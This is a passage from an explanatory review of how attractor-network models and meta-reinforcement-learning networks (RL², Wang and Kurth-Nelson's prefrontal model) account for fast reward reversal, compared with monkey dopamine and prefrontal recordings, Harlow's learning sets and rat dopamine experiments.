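| 5 | Triangle | Square pays | Triangle with punishment | Hold back | Nothing |
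| 6 (reversal) | Square | Square pays | Square with reward | Lick | No juice, and the rule switches back |

A gradual learner would get trial 4 wrong. The model licks for the square even though the square has not yet brought a reward in the run. It does so because the failure on trial 3 changed the rule that determines what both shapes mean.

The model reverses without learning in the usual sense, because the missing reward does not strengthen or weaken any connection. Synaptic depression does weaken synapses temporarily, but it builds up whenever a rule is active, whether or not rewards arrive, and then fades. The network's activity holds the current rule, and the temporary state of its synapses reflects which rule has been active recently.

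### Limits of the switch

Deco and Rolls do not discuss some consequences of this way of switching. Because the network restarts from irregular firing, the rule that was just active could sometimes win again, and the model would then need a second failure before it switched. That might be why the monkey in the published trace apparently needed two errors to switch after one reversal. Such lapses should be more common when reversals follow each other closely, since the active rule's synapses have had little time to weaken and the other rule's have had little time to recover. In the simulation, three trials were enough time for this. The experiment at Fudan University left at least eight trials between reversals, so it could not have shown this effect.

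Uncertain rewards are a bigger problem, because the error signal comes after every missing reward and the circuit cannot add up evidence over several trials. On a 70/30 schedule, it would tend to switch after a single failure, while the inferring learner described earlier would wait for four in a row. The circuit suits tasks in which a single failure proves that the options have swapped.

The model's error signal is also shorter than the recorded one. It lasts 50 milliseconds, whereas Rolls reports that the macaque error neurons fire for 8 to 10 seconds. If these neurons suppressed the rule network for that long, both sets of synapses might recover completely, and nothing would favour the new rule. With the one-second recovery time that Rolls and Deco used in a later model, eight seconds of silence would remove more than 99.9% of the difference between the two sets. Perhaps only the start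 of the firing resets the rule, and the rest does something else.

### Where the error signal comes from

In the 2005 simulation, the modellers supplied the error signal themselves. In their 2016 paper, Rolls and Deco tried to explain its origin with another attractor network of 800 excitatory and 200 inhibitory neurons. Its reward and non-reward populations, with 80 neurons each, compete through shared inhibition.

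A stimulus that predicts reward activates the reward population. Synaptic depression then weakens the population's firing, which falls to about 15 spikes per second two seconds after the stimulus if no reward arrives. The non-reward population, now free of most of the inhibition, starts firing and continues for about two seconds. Its neurons excite one another slightly more strongly than those in the reward population (2.22 compared with 2.1 in the model's units), which helps it become active without a signal of its own.

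If a reward does arrive, it keeps the reward population active, and the non-reward population stays at about 3 spikes per second. A punishment reduces the input to the reward population, which lets the non-reward population take over immediately.

In this model, a missing reward produces an error signal only after synaptic depression has weakened the reward population's firing, so the speed of depression sets the delay. Rolls and Deco accept that the network would need a separate timer if rewards normally came after longer delays. When food approaching a macaque is withdrawn, some neurons start firing at the same moment that neurons signalling expected reward fall silent. Rolls and Deco see this as evidence for the model's competition between reward and error populations.

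Rolls and Deco doubt that dopamine neurons could compute this error. These neurons already fire slowly, so they can signal a missing reward only by slowing slightly more. Rolls and Deco also know of no midbrain signals for expected and actual reward that the neurons could compare. They suggest that the orbitofrontal cortex computes the error and sends it to the dopamine system.

By 2020 Rolls and colleagues had combined the two models into one account, in which the non-reward network resets the rule network, and the rule then changes the value of the stimuli. They consider this more biologically detailed than models that represent the rule as an abstract state and switch it by Q-learning, a standard model-free method.

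The 2016 model still depends on its designers. They chose how strongly each population excites itself by testing which values produced the right behaviour. They also programmed the effect of punishment directly, by lowering the input to the reward population when punishment arrived.

### What the designers supplied

The circuit reverses quickly largely because it has only two rules. With two shapes that can each bring juice or saline, there are four possible arrangements: only the triangle brings juice, only the square does, both do, or neither does. Deco and Rolls gave the circuit populations for only the first two, so the knowledge that the shapes trade places was built in before the first trial. When the triangle fails to bring juice, the only alternative is that the square now does. If the circuit also had a rule for "neither", the same failure would leave it unclear whether to lick for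 the square.

The designers also decided which populations each rule excites and what the error signal does. To find suitable connection strengths, they used a mean-field analysis, which replaces individual neurons with the average firing rate of each population. This let them predict the network's behaviour with many different settings. They then ran the full spiking simulation with settings that produced the behaviour they wanted.

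The same principle extends to more rules. Stemme and colleagues modelled the Wisconsin card sorting task, in which people have to discover whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and the correct rule changes without warning. Deco and Rolls explain that after each reset, such a network returns to the state that has been inactive longest, because that state's synapses have recovered most. This is a sensible way to search through a few known rules, but it doesn't use any information from the error about which rule is now correct, and it cannot produce a rule for which the network has no population of neurons.

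Deco and Rolls suggest that a brain could acquire many of this circuit's connections through associative learning, which strengthens connections between neurons that fire together. Fusi and colleagues had shown that this kind of learning can form attractors. The rule populations are harder to explain. Before an animal has learned that the rewarded shape switches, nothing obvious would make one group of neurons fire whenever the triangle is rewarded and another whenever the square is. Associative learning could strengthen those groups once they existed, but something else would have to form them.

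New stimuli raise a similar difficulty, because a circuit built for a triangle and a square has no populations of neurons for other pictures. Deco and Rolls recognise that a brain could need an enormous number of specialised neurons to cover every combination. They point out that prefrontal neurons change what they respond to as tasks require. This may well be the answer, but the circuit does not include the learning that would change the neurons' responses.

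Animals tend to become faster over a series of reversals, and *A neural network model for the orbitofrontal cortex and task space acquisition* treats this improvement as a sign that they are learning the structure of the task. Deco and Rolls's circuit does not improve in this way, because it can switch after one failure from the first reversal.

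## How slow training gives a recurrent network a fast way of learning

Deco and Rolls built two rules into their circuit before the first trial. A network that starts without rules has to learn something equivalent from experience, and it must then be able to switch much faster than it learned. Machine learning researchers worked out how to train such a network before anyone used the method to explain the prefrontal cortex.

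### Networks that learn with fixed weights

Cotter and Conwell (1990), in *Fixed-weight networks can learn*, proved that recurrent networks with fixed weights can approximate learning algorithms that normally work by changing weights. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not how to find them.

Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell (2001), in *Learning to Learn Using Gradient Descent*, trained a recurrent network to work out new functions from examples. On each step, the network received a number x and the correct y for the previous step, and had to produce the y that matched the new x. Each training episode used a different function from the same family. Over many episodes, the network needed fewer and fewer examples to work out a new function, and after training it could do this with its weights held constant.

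That method needs a teacher to supply the right answer after every step. An animal in a reversal task finds out only the result of its own choice, so it also has to decide when to try something else. In late 2016 two groups extended the method to learning from rewards. One was the Berkeley and OpenAI group that proposed RL², described earlier. The other, at DeepMind, an AI company in London, called the approach deep meta-reinforcement learning in *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016).

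Both groups tested their networks on bandit problems, in which each of several options, or "arms", gives a reward with its own unknown probability. The learner has to balance trying different arms against choosing the one that has done best so far. Duan and colleagues drew each arm's probability at random and compared RL² with hand-designed methods, including Thompson sampling and the Gittins index. Thompson sampling draws a plausible reward probability for each arm from the learner's current beliefs and picks the arm with the highest draw. The Gittins index also counts what the learner could gain from knowing more about an arm, and is optimal when the learner plays indefinitely and discounts later rewards.

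| Arms | Choices | Random choice | Thompson sampling | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 50 | 10 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 500 | 249.8 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The figures are average total rewards over 1,000 problems. RL² did about as well as the designed methods except on the largest problem, where it scored well below the Gittins index. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate choices made with the Gittins index, and it then scored as well as the index. So the network could carry out the better strategy, but the slow reinforcement learning had not produced it.

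Wang and colleagues were more interested in tasks with a structure that a learner could exploit. In one, ten arms gave fixed rewards: nine gave 1, and a target arm, which changed from episode to episode, gave 5. An eleventh arm never gave more than 1, but its reward showed which arm was the target (0.2 meant the second arm, for example). Each episode lasted five trials. A learner that searches the ten arms at random and stays with the target after finding it receives 11 on average. One that tries the eleventh arm first and then chooses the target receives an average of 0.55 on the first trial and 5 on each of the other four, for a total of 20.55. The trained network used this second strategy, even though the eleventh arm had the lowest average immediate reward.

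The network learns to explore without being programmed to. The review *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, in RL², the need to explore is implicit in the training objective. Training maximizes total reward over a series of attempts at one task, so information gathered early can increase the reward on later attempts.

### The model of the prefrontal cortex

Wang and Kurth-Nelson, with six colleagues, turned this method into a theory of the brain in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018). The theory has three premises:

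- The prefrontal cortex forms a recurrent network together with the parts of the basal ganglia and thalamus that connect to it. (The basal ganglia, which include the striatum, and the thalamus lie deep in the brain.)
- Dopamine carries a reward prediction error, which adjusts the weights of this network by model-free learning.
- Animals face a series of related tasks, so they have to keep adapting.

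Wang and Kurth-Nelson took all three conditions from earlier research. They add the claims that together these conditions are enough to produce meta-reinforcement learning, and that the inner loop can be quite different from the outer one.

At each step, the simulated network receives the current observation, its last action and the reward that followed. The observation and the action are each coded as a list of zeros with a single 1, and the reward as a number. The bandit simulations have no observations, so the network receives the trial number instead.

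These inputs feed 48 recurrent units in most of the simulations. The units are of a type called long short-term memory, or LSTM. An ordinary recurrent network recomputes all its activity at each step, so it has to learn a very precise set of weights just to keep a piece of information unchanged. An LSTM unit copies its memory forward by default and uses gates to change it:

c(t) = g_keep(t) · c(t−1) + g_in(t) · tanh(W x(t) + U h(t−1) + b)

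h(t) = g_out(t) · tanh(c(t))

Here c is the unit's memory, h is the activity that it passes on, x is the input, and tanh is a function that keeps values between −1 and 1. W and U are weights, and b is a constant that training also adjusts. The gates g_keep, g_in and g_out are numbers between 0 and 1. They control how much of the old memory survives, how much new information enters, and how much of the memory affects the rest of the network. Each gate has its own weights and depends on the current input and the network's previous activity. For example,

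g_keep(t) = σ(W_keep x(t) + U_keep h(t−1) + b_keep)

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

The gates may have a counterpart in the brain, because one theory holds that the striatum controls what information enters the prefrontal cortex. But that theory was inspired by LSTM networks, so the resemblance is weak evidence that either describes the brain. Wang and Kurth-Nelson say that their effect requires only recurrence, not a particular kind of gate.

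The network has two outputs. One gives a probability for each available action, and the network picks its action at random according to these probabilities. The other is a single number that estimates the value of the network's current situation.

Most of the simulations treat the whole prefrontal cortex as one network without specialised regions. The model therefore neither supports nor contradicts Rolls's view that the orbitofrontal cortex carries out the reversal. Wang and Kurth-Nelson mention evidence that this region represents rewards and latent states, both of which their theory requires, but they leave the question of what each region does to later work.

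### A reversal worked through by hand

A single memory unit is enough to show how a reward can change the next choice while the weights stay fixed. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose that one of two arms always pays and the other never does, and that the arms sometimes swap. Let e be +1 when the last trial suggested that the left arm pays, because left won or right failed, and −1 when it suggested the opposite. The memory follows

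c = 0.4c + e

and the probability of choosing left is 1/(1 + exp(−3c)). A second network is identical except that its gates have different settings, which give c = 0.9c + 0.2e.

| Trial | Choice and result | Memory before the choice, first network | Chance of choosing left, first network | Chance of choosing left, second network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left, reward | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | Left, reward | 1.00 | 95% | 65% |
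| 3 (arms have swapped) | Left, no reward | 1.40 | 99% | 76% |
| 4 | Right, reward | −0.44 | 21% | 60% |
| 5 | | −1.18 | 3% | 45% |

After the failure on trial 3, the first network prefers the right arm, even though it has never received a reward there. The same would happen after a longer run of rewards on the left, because the memory never rises above 1.67. Even from that level, one failure brings it down to −0.33, which leaves a 27% chance of choosing left. After a long run of rewards, the second network needs seven failures to change its preference.

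Both networks behave like the update rule V = V + a(r − V), applied to evidence about both arms at once. The learning rate a equals one minus the keep gate, so it is 0.6 in the first network and 0.1 in the second. In a real LSTM, the gate also depends on the network's input and activity, so the learning rate can rise and fall from trial to trial even though the weights stay fixed.

The example leaves out how the network computes e. It has to combine the last action with the last reward, because a reward means opposite things after left and after right. Adding the two inputs isn't enough, so the network would need other units or gates to combine them. In one of the 2018 simulations, Wang and Kurth-Nelson found units that carried this combination, along with units for the last action, the last reward and the current value of an option. Tsutsui and colleagues had found neurons for the same four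 quantities in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex of monkeys doing the task.

### How prediction errors set the weights

Training has to find weights that make the gates behave usefully. Wang and Kurth-Nelson used a standard method called advantage actor-critic. The "actor" is the output that chooses actions, and the "critic" is the output that estimates value. After a stretch of experience, the method adds up the rewards that followed each step and compares the total with what the critic predicted:

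R_t = r_t + γr_(t+1) + … + γ^(k−1) r_(t+k−1) + γ^k V_(t+k)

δ_t = R_t − V_t

It then changes the weights by

Δθ = α [ δ_t ∂log π(a_t)/∂θ + β_v δ_t ∂V_t/∂θ + β_e ∂H_t/∂θ ]

added up over the steps in the stretch.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ, Δθ | The network's weights, and the change in them |
| α | Learning rate of the outer loop, 0.0007 in most simulations |
| a_t, π(a_t) | The action taken at step t, and the probability the network gave it |
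| r_t | The reward for that action |
| V_t | The critic's estimate of value at step t |
| γ | Discount factor, 0.9 in most simulations |
| k | Number of steps from t to the end of the stretch |
| R_t | Discounted rewards over those k steps, plus the estimated value of what comes after |
| δ_t | Reward prediction error |
| H_t | Entropy of the action probabilities, which is highest when all actions are equally likely |
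| β_v, β_e | Strength of the second and third terms, both 0.05 in most simulations |

The first term makes an action more likely if its outcome was better than the critic predicted and less likely if it was worse. The second moves the critic's estimate towards the rewards received. The third keeps the network from settling on one action too early. When k is 1, δ_t is the prediction error that neuroscientists attribute to dopamine.

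Training produces a fast learning process even though the formula contains no term for one or for reversals. This happens because the network's choices depend on its activity, which contains traces of earlier rewards. Suppose the network happens to choose left twice in a row and is rewarded both times. If the second reward is larger than predicted, training strengthens both a general preference for left and the tendency to choose left when the activity carries a trace of a reward for left. In other episodes the right arm is rewarded, and training strengthens the preference for right. Over many episodes the general preferences cancel out, while the tendency to choose the recently rewarded arm keeps growing.

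Dopamine might supply δ_t, which is one number for the whole network, but it could not supply the derivatives in the formula, which are different for every weight because they measure how much each one contributed to a choice. The simulations calculate these derivatives with backpropagation through time, which traces each choice back through as many as 300 steps of earlier activity. How a brain could get this information, or learn without it, is an open problem for the theory.

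The whole procedure runs as follows:

1. The program draws a task at random, for instance by picking a reward probability for each of two arms. The network doesn't receive these probabilities.
2. The program resets the network's activity to a starting state. The weights keep the values they had at the end of the previous task.
3. On each trial, the network receives its inputs, updates its activity, chooses an action and gets the outcome. Its activity carries over to the next trial.
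4. At the end of a stretch of trials, the program calculates the prediction errors and changes the weights. In the bandit simulations this happens once per episode, after 100 trials.
5. The program draws a new task and returns to step 2.
6. After training, the experimenters freeze the weights and test the network on new tasks. They still reset the activity at the start of each one, but they skip step 4.

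Duan and colleagues reset the activity at the same point. In their maze experiment the network explored each maze twice, and its activity carried over between attempts so that it could retain the target's location. In small mazes the average successful route fell from 52 steps on the first attempt to 39 on the second. The network sometimes lost the target's location and searched again.

### Why the theory needs all three premises

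With fixed weights, a network without recurrence always gives the same action probabilities for the same input. It could still reverse in the simplest task by staying after a win and switching after a loss, because its input includes the last action and the last reward. But in the button-pressing task that Rolls and colleagues gave to people, it would have no record of which shape had just lost points, because the only shape in its input is the current one. It also couldn't add up several failures on a 70/30 schedule.

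Mirowski and colleagues compared networks with and without recurrence in a maze experiment, which Wang and colleagues discuss. The recurrent network took about 100 steps to find a hidden goal the first time and about 30 on later visits. The network without recurrence didn't improve. But it received only the current image, while the recurrent network also received its past actions and rewards, so the two networks differed in their inputs as well as in memory.

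The network's memory is useful only if it includes information about rewards. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward from the network's input, it performed at chance on every bandit task, even the easiest, although prediction errors had still changed its weights during the same training. Rewards therefore have two separate roles in the model, training the weights and providing input about how the latest choice turned out.

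Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018), in a blog post with the same title as the paper, go further and take the networks' success with frozen weights as evidence that the dopamine-like signal itself conveys information about the rules of a task. In most of the simulations, though, the reward reaches the network as an ordinary input, and according to the paper the taste of juice would serve equally well. The main results show that the network needs to receive rewards in some form, but not that dopamine delivers them. The next section describes a separate simulation of dopamine's role, which gives more direct evidence on this question.

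The second premise, training by prediction errors, is the least essential to the computation. The network that Duan and colleagues trained by imitation also adapted through its activity, and it performed better than the one trained on rewards. Prediction errors matter to the theory because an animal normally has no expert to imitate, and because dopamine seems to provide them. They also make the theory relevant to Rolls's account, in which the dopamine signal builds habits.

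To acquire a fast way of learning, the network must be trained on a series of tasks. Suppose it chooses between two arms, one of which gives a reward on 75% of trials and the other on 25%. If left were always the better arm, the weights could permanently store the best strategy, which is to choose left every time. If left is better in only half of the episodes, any fixed preference yields an average of 0.5 rewards per trial. The network can do better only by using the rewards from the current episode, which could bring its average close to 0.75. The tasks must also have something in common, or experience with one would not help with the next.

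### Bandits with frozen weights

For the main bandit test, Wang and colleagues trained the network on 20,000 episodes of 100 trials each. They drew each arm's reward probability independently, anywhere between 0 and 1. They then froze the weights and tested the network on 300 new episodes.

Wang and colleagues measured the network's performance by regret, the expected reward a learner gives up by choosing the worse arm, added up over trials. With arms that give a reward 75% and 25% of the time, each wrong choice adds 0.5 to regret, so choosing at random gives a regret of about 25 over 100 trials. The frozen network had less regret than Thompson sampling and UCB, a method that gives a bonus to arms the learner has tried less often, but more than the Gittins index. These results come from the best 5 of 100 randomly chosen training settings, so they show what the method can achieve rather than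 how it typically performs. To keep the selection fair, they picked the settings on one half of the test episodes and reported the results from the other half.

Wang and Kurth-Nelson introduced their theory with the same simulations. Their network tries both arms at first and gradually settles on the better one, taking longer when the arms give a reward 60% and 40% of the time than when they give one 75% and 25% of the time. Since the weights can't change during the test, this improvement must come from the network's activity.

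A second version of the test shows that the fast learning process depends on what the network experienced in training. During training, the two reward probabilities always summed to 1, so a good left arm meant a bad right arm. On the same 75/25 problem, a network trained this way found the better arm sooner than one trained on independent arms.

To see where the advantage comes from, suppose every reward probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start, and the first choice, left, is rewarded. The estimated chance of reward on the left rises from 1/2 to 2/3 in both versions. If the arms are independent, the estimate for the right stays at 1/2. If their probabilities sum to 1, it falls to 1/3, which doubles the gap between the arms. The trained network's weights evidently contain something like knowledge of this relation between the arms, which one-trial reversal also requires.

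The knowledge hurts performance when it is wrong for the task. Wang and colleagues found that networks trained on linked arms did worse on independent arms than networks trained on independent arms, and vice versa. Within the linked tasks, however, networks trained only on 75/25 arms did at least as well on 60/40 arms as networks trained on 60/40 arms.

The simulation of Tsutsui's monkeys included a different check on whether a network merely memorises its training tasks. In the monkeys' task, an arm becomes more likely to give a reward the longer it goes unchosen, and monkeys divide their choices between the arms roughly in proportion to the rewards each has given. Wang and Kurth-Nelson left some ranges of reward probability out of the training. When they tested the network on those ranges with its weights frozen, it divided its choices in the same way.

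### A learning rate that changes with the task

How fast a learner should update depends on how often the world changes. When reward probabilities are stable, a single failure is probably bad luck and should count for little, but when they swap often, old results go out of date and the latest one should count for more. In 2007 Behrens and colleagues found that people adjust in this way. Participants chose between two options, and their choices implied a higher learning rate in periods when the reward probabilities kept changing than in periods when they held steady. Activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex followed a Bayesian model's estimate of the volatility, or rate of change.

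Wang and Kurth-Nelson trained a network on 40,000 episodes of a similar task, each with 200 trials. These 8 million trials would take more than a year at one every five seconds without a break. The researchers then froze the weights and ran 400 test episodes. In the stable half of each episode, one arm had a 75% chance of giving a reward and the other had a 25% chance. In the volatile half, the probabilities were 80% and 20% and switched between the arms every 25 trials. Either half could come first.

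Wang and Kurth-Nelson measured the network's effective learning rate by fitting the gradual update rule to its choices in windows of ten trials. The fitted rate was higher in the volatile periods, as it was in people. It was also orders of magnitude above 0.00005, the learning rate they had used to train the weights.

They present this gap as a concrete sign that the two learning processes are different. But the two numbers measure different things, since one sets the size of each weight change and the other is the fraction by which an estimate of value moves towards the latest reward. The test with frozen weights is better evidence, because the network still adjusted its choices, and how fast it adjusted them, while the outer loop's learning rate was effectively zero.

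The network had to estimate volatility from its own recent history, since no input supplied it. On average, 37% of the units differed significantly in activity between the stable and volatile periods, even after the analysis controlled for the previous reward, the next action and the current reward probability. This figure may be too high, because the volatile period is always either the first or second half of a test episode, so a unit whose activity drifted over time could also pass the test. Wang and Kurth-Nelson also compared units across episodes at the same trial, which avoids this problem, but the 37% comes from the analysis within episodes.

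The training tasks made volatility especially useful to track. In the volatile periods of training, one arm always gave a reward and the other never did, so a single failure showed that the arms had swapped. In the stable periods, the arms gave rewards 75% and 25% of the time, so even the better arm often failed without a swap. The network could therefore earn more reward by learning to respond differently to failures in the two kinds of period. Wang and Kurth-Nelson say they chose this arrangement partly because it makes adjusting the learning rate matter more for reward. They report similar results after training the network on the task model that Behrens and colleagues had used, but they don't show the data.

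An earlier experiment found the same kind of adjustment. Wang and colleagues trained a network on two arms whose reward probabilities changed slowly in some episodes and quickly in others. The network had less regret than a learner that used the update rule with the best fixed learning rate (0.5). The rule described the network's choices better when its learning rate could differ between slow and fast episodes. The fit improved again when the rule allowed for occasional choices unrelated to value, which suggests that the network had learned something close to the update rule but not identical to it.

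## What the trained network reproduces when rewards reverse

Wang and Kurth-Nelson tested their theory by training networks on tasks that other researchers had given to animals, then freezing the weights and comparing the networks with the animals. Four of these comparisons bear on reversal. The most important concerns an option that the learner has not tried since the rewards swapped, because gradual updating leaves that option's value unchanged.

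### Learning about one target from the other

Bromberg-Martin, Matsumoto and colleagues (2010), in *A Pallidus-Habenula-Dopamine Pathway Signals Inferred Stimulus Values*, trained four macaques on an eye-movement task. On each trial a target appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the monkey had to look at it whether or not it would bring juice. Only one side brought juice for 24 trials, and then the rewarded side switched without warning. The monkeys moved their eyes faster towards a target when they expected juice.

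Suppose left targets have brought juice, and now one brings none. If the next target appears on the right, the monkey has not seen a right target since the rewards reversed. The monkeys still looked at it quickly, and their dopamine neurons, which fire more for a target that predicts juice, also changed their responses.

Bromberg-Martin and colleagues measured the size of this change with a reversal index:

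RI = (D_now − D_before) / (D_after − D_before)

Here D is the neurons' firing for the newly rewarded target minus their firing for the other target. D_before is this difference before the neurons' firing responds to the swap, and D_after is the difference late in the new block. An index of 0 means no reversal, and 1 means complete reversal.

They recorded 64 dopamine neurons in two of the monkeys. On the second trial after a swap, the index was not detectably different from 1 if the same side appeared again, but only about 0.75 if the other side did. Because the calculation sets D_before equal to −D_after, an index of 0.75 means the neurons already favoured the correct target, but only half as strongly as they eventually would. The monkeys' reaction times showed a similar gap. These two animals evidently combined inference with direct experience.

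The other two monkeys relied more fully on inference. In one of them, the index for reaction times was 1.10 on both kinds of trial. In this pair, the researchers recorded from the lateral habenula, a small structure that inhibits dopamine neurons, and from cells that send signals to it, but not from dopamine neurons themselves.

Wang and Kurth-Nelson gave their network a similar task with blocks of five trials. The rewarded target had a 50% chance of changing at the start of each block. After one surprising outcome, the network's prediction error for the other target reversed, as the dopamine responses had.

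This happens because the prediction error depends on the network's own estimate of value. No reward arrives when a target appears, so the error at that moment is the change in expected reward, ignoring discounting. Before the target appears, the network's estimate is 0.5, since either side could come up. A target on the rewarded side raises the estimate to 1, an error of +0.5, and a target on the other side lowers it to 0, an error of −0.5. After the left target goes unrewarded, a network that infers the swap therefore has an error of +0.5 when the right target appears. A gradual learner with a learning rate of 0.1 still values the left at 0.9 and the right at 0. If its estimate before each target is the average of the two, its error for the right target is −0.45.

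The network's activity changed just as abruptly. When Wang and Kurth-Nelson reduced the activity to its two main dimensions, it formed one cluster when the left target was rewarded and another when the right one was. After a surprising outcome, the activity started the next trial in the other cluster. These clusters play the same role as the two rule populations in Deco and Rolls's circuit, but here training produced them. Activity must have carried over from one block to the next, because a reset would have erased any expectation that the old target would be rewarded. However, the paper's general methods describe a reset at the start of every episode.

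The brain may have a counterpart. Bromberg-Martin and colleagues mention neurons that Watanabe and Hikosaka found in 2005 in the caudate nucleus, part of the striatum. Some were active during blocks in which one side was rewarded, and others when the other side was. Their activity switched within a single trial after the rewarded side changed, but it was unknown whether the brain used these neurons to infer values.

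The network matches the dopamine data imperfectly, because the monkeys' dopamine response to inferred value was weaker than the network's. Wang and Kurth-Nelson acknowledge this and note that habenula recordings from other animals look more like the network's results. But those recordings come from the two monkeys that inferred more fully, so they do not show that dopamine neurons ever reverse completely by inference.

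Practice may account for some of the gap. The monkeys had done about 30,000 trials, or about 1,250 reversals at 24 trials per block. The network trained on 500,000 trials with about 50,000 reversals. Dopamine may also have still been changing the monkeys' synapses during the test, which would have favoured the target they had just seen. But those changes would have to be much faster than the theory assumes to produce so large a difference after one trial.

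### Past choices, rewards and values in prefrontal neurons

To reverse through activity alone, a network has to carry the results of recent choices forward and turn them into values. Tsutsui, Grabenhorst and colleagues (2016), in *A dynamic code for economic object valuation in prefrontal cortex neurons*, looked for this process in 205 neurons from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. The monkeys chose between two pictures. Once a reward became available for a picture, it stayed available until the monkey chose that picture. If a picture has a base probability p and the monkey has passed it over for n trials, the chance that a reward is waiting is

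1 − (1 − p)^(n+1)

A picture with a base probability of 10% therefore reaches 41% after four trials, which makes it slightly better than a 40% picture that the monkey has chosen every time. The base probabilities also changed between blocks, so the monkeys had to keep revising their estimates.

In 58% of the neurons, activity varied with the value of a picture, often before the pictures appeared. In 47 neurons, activity early in a trial reflected what had happened on the previous trial, and later activity reflected current value, as we would expect if these neurons were helping to work out the new value. Activity reflected individual past events less often. Of 1,222 responses that Tsutsui and colleagues examined, 9% varied with the last outcome, 7% with the last picture chosen and 6% with the combination of the two. About 5% would pass such a test by chance.

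Wang and Kurth-Nelson found units in their network for the same quantities. Some units followed the last action and the last reward, which is unsurprising because the network received both as inputs. The units for their combination and for value are more informative because the network had to compute those quantities. Still, almost any learner that did well on this task would need to compute them, so the result fits the theory without favouring it over its rivals.

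The match also holds only if the network's left and right actions stand for the pictures the monkeys chose between. Those pictures swapped sides at random, and the neurons combined the last outcome with the picture chosen. Responses that combined the outcome with the direction of the eye movement were no more common than expected by chance. Wang and Kurth-Nelson say that their version of the task ignores this distinction between picture and direction.

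The location of these neurons is a more serious difficulty for Rolls's theory. They were in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, and Tsutsui and colleagues note that nobody had found the same progression from recent rewards to value in orbitofrontal neurons. They suggest that the two areas may contribute differently to decisions, or that the difference comes from the tasks. Most orbitofrontal experiments of this type used cues that signaled each option's value to the monkey.

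### Solving a new problem after one trial

The tasks so far reused the same options. In 1949, Harry Harlow tested whether monkeys could apply their experience to objects they had never seen. He introduced the term "learning set", and Thomas (2012), in *Learning set formation and conceptualization*, quotes his definition: "learning how to learn efficiently in the situations the animal frequently encounters".

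*Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys* (Medin, 1972) reviews Harlow's results. Harlow's monkeys worked through 344 problems, each with a new pair of objects, one of which always hid food. The first choice in each problem could only be a guess, so second-trial accuracy measures how much the monkeys learned from one outcome. They chose correctly on 52% of second trials in the first eight problems and on more than 90% in the last 112. Wang and Kurth-Nelson slightly exaggerate when they describe this as perfect performance.

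A monkey that guesses wrong has to switch to an object that has never been rewarded, much as in one-trial reversal. Early in training, monkeys did better after a correct guess than after a wrong one, but Medin reports that experienced monkeys usually did better after a wrong one. Gradual updating has trouble explaining this. If new objects start with a value of 0, finding nothing under one produces no prediction error, so the learner would choose at random on the next trial.

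Learning sets and reversal also seem to share a strategy. Medin describes an experiment by Schusterman in which chimpanzees learned many reversals of reward between a single pair of objects. When given new objects, they were immediately accurate on the second trial. Monkeys need more varied experience. In one experiment by Riopelle, 2,000 trials on six fixed problems gave them little advantage with new objects. In another, monkeys practised with every pairing of just four objects, so the object rewarded in one problem could be the wrong choice in the next. They then did very well with new objects. This supports the premise that a learner must face a series of related tasks whose solutions change.

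Wang and Kurth-Nelson turned Harlow's problems into pairs of photographs on a simulated screen and added an image-processing network to their model. Each pair lasted six trials. After training, they froze the weights and tested the network on photographs not used in training. It performed at chance on the first trial and almost perfectly from the second. They also trained the same model on a version of the task in which a new photograph replaced the unrewarded one on every trial. It did equally well, so it must have been able to keep track of which photograph was rewarded.

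Only 14 of the 50 training runs reached top performance, and the published learning curves average those 14. The other 36 may have fallen short for reasons other than trouble finding the rule, because the network also had to learn to process images, keep facing the screen and hold its gaze on a central cross. Even the successful runs took about 100,000 episodes in each of 32 parallel copies of the task, or some 3.2 million problems. Counting only from when a successful network began to beat chance, the median was 4,875 episodes, at least 14 times as many problems as Harlow's monkeys had.

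The network's task was also easier in one respect, because the network lost a point for choosing the wrong photograph, whereas Harlow's monkeys only found an empty well. A loss shifts even a gradual learner's preference toward the other photograph.

According to Medin, monkeys can also remember a choice between two objects almost perfectly for at least 24 hours after only six trials. In this simulation, the network's activity returned to zero after each pair and its weights were frozen, so it could retain nothing about the old photographs. The monkeys' brains must have stored the result of their fast learning in some lasting form, which the model lacks. Wang and Kurth-Nelson ask how their theory would work with a system for remembering individual episodes.

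Medin doubts that learning sets require an abstract rule. In his theory, expecting a reward produces feedback that is similar from one problem to the next, and monkeys carry over their response to it. The simulation cannot settle this, because a network could reach the same scores with or without such a rule.

### Changing the dopamine signal

The fourth comparison concerns whether dopamine itself signals the outcome of a choice to the prefrontal cortex. In an experiment by Colin Stopper, Stan Floresco and colleagues, rats chose between a lever that always gave a small reward and one that gave either a large reward or nothing. The University of British Columbia's *Chemical signals in the brain help guide risky decisions* explains that the researchers turned dopamine signals on or off just after certain outcomes. Stopper (2014) reports in *Dopaminergic mechanisms guiding probabilistic choice*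 that rats took more risks when a dopamine area was stimulated after a gamble yielded nothing, and fewer when the lateral habenula was stimulated after a gamble yielded the large reward.

To simulate this, Wang and Kurth-Nelson split their network into two parts. One estimated value and received rewards as before, while the other chose the actions and received the prediction error in place of the reward. The safe lever always gave 1 point, and the risky lever gave 4 points either 50% or 12.5% of the time. The researchers then changed the prediction error after particular outcomes. In the table, V is the reward the network expected, and the errors leave out any later rewards.

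| Outcome | Normal error | Altered error | Effect on rats and network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky lever pays | 4 − V | −V | Fewer risky choices |
| Safe lever pays | 1 − V | −V | More risky choices |
| Risky lever fails | −V | 1 − V | More risky choices |

Since the weights were frozen, the altered signal could affect choices only by changing the network's activity. Wang and Kurth-Nelson call their interpretation radically different from the usual explanation of the rat experiment, which is that dopamine strengthens or weakens the connections that produced the last choice.

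The network's response follows almost directly from its design. Subtracting 4 from a risky win leaves the same error as a loss, and the part of the network that selects actions has no other information about the reward, whereas a rat can still taste the food. In the main version of the model, where the reward itself is an input, changing the dopamine signal during the test would have had no effect.

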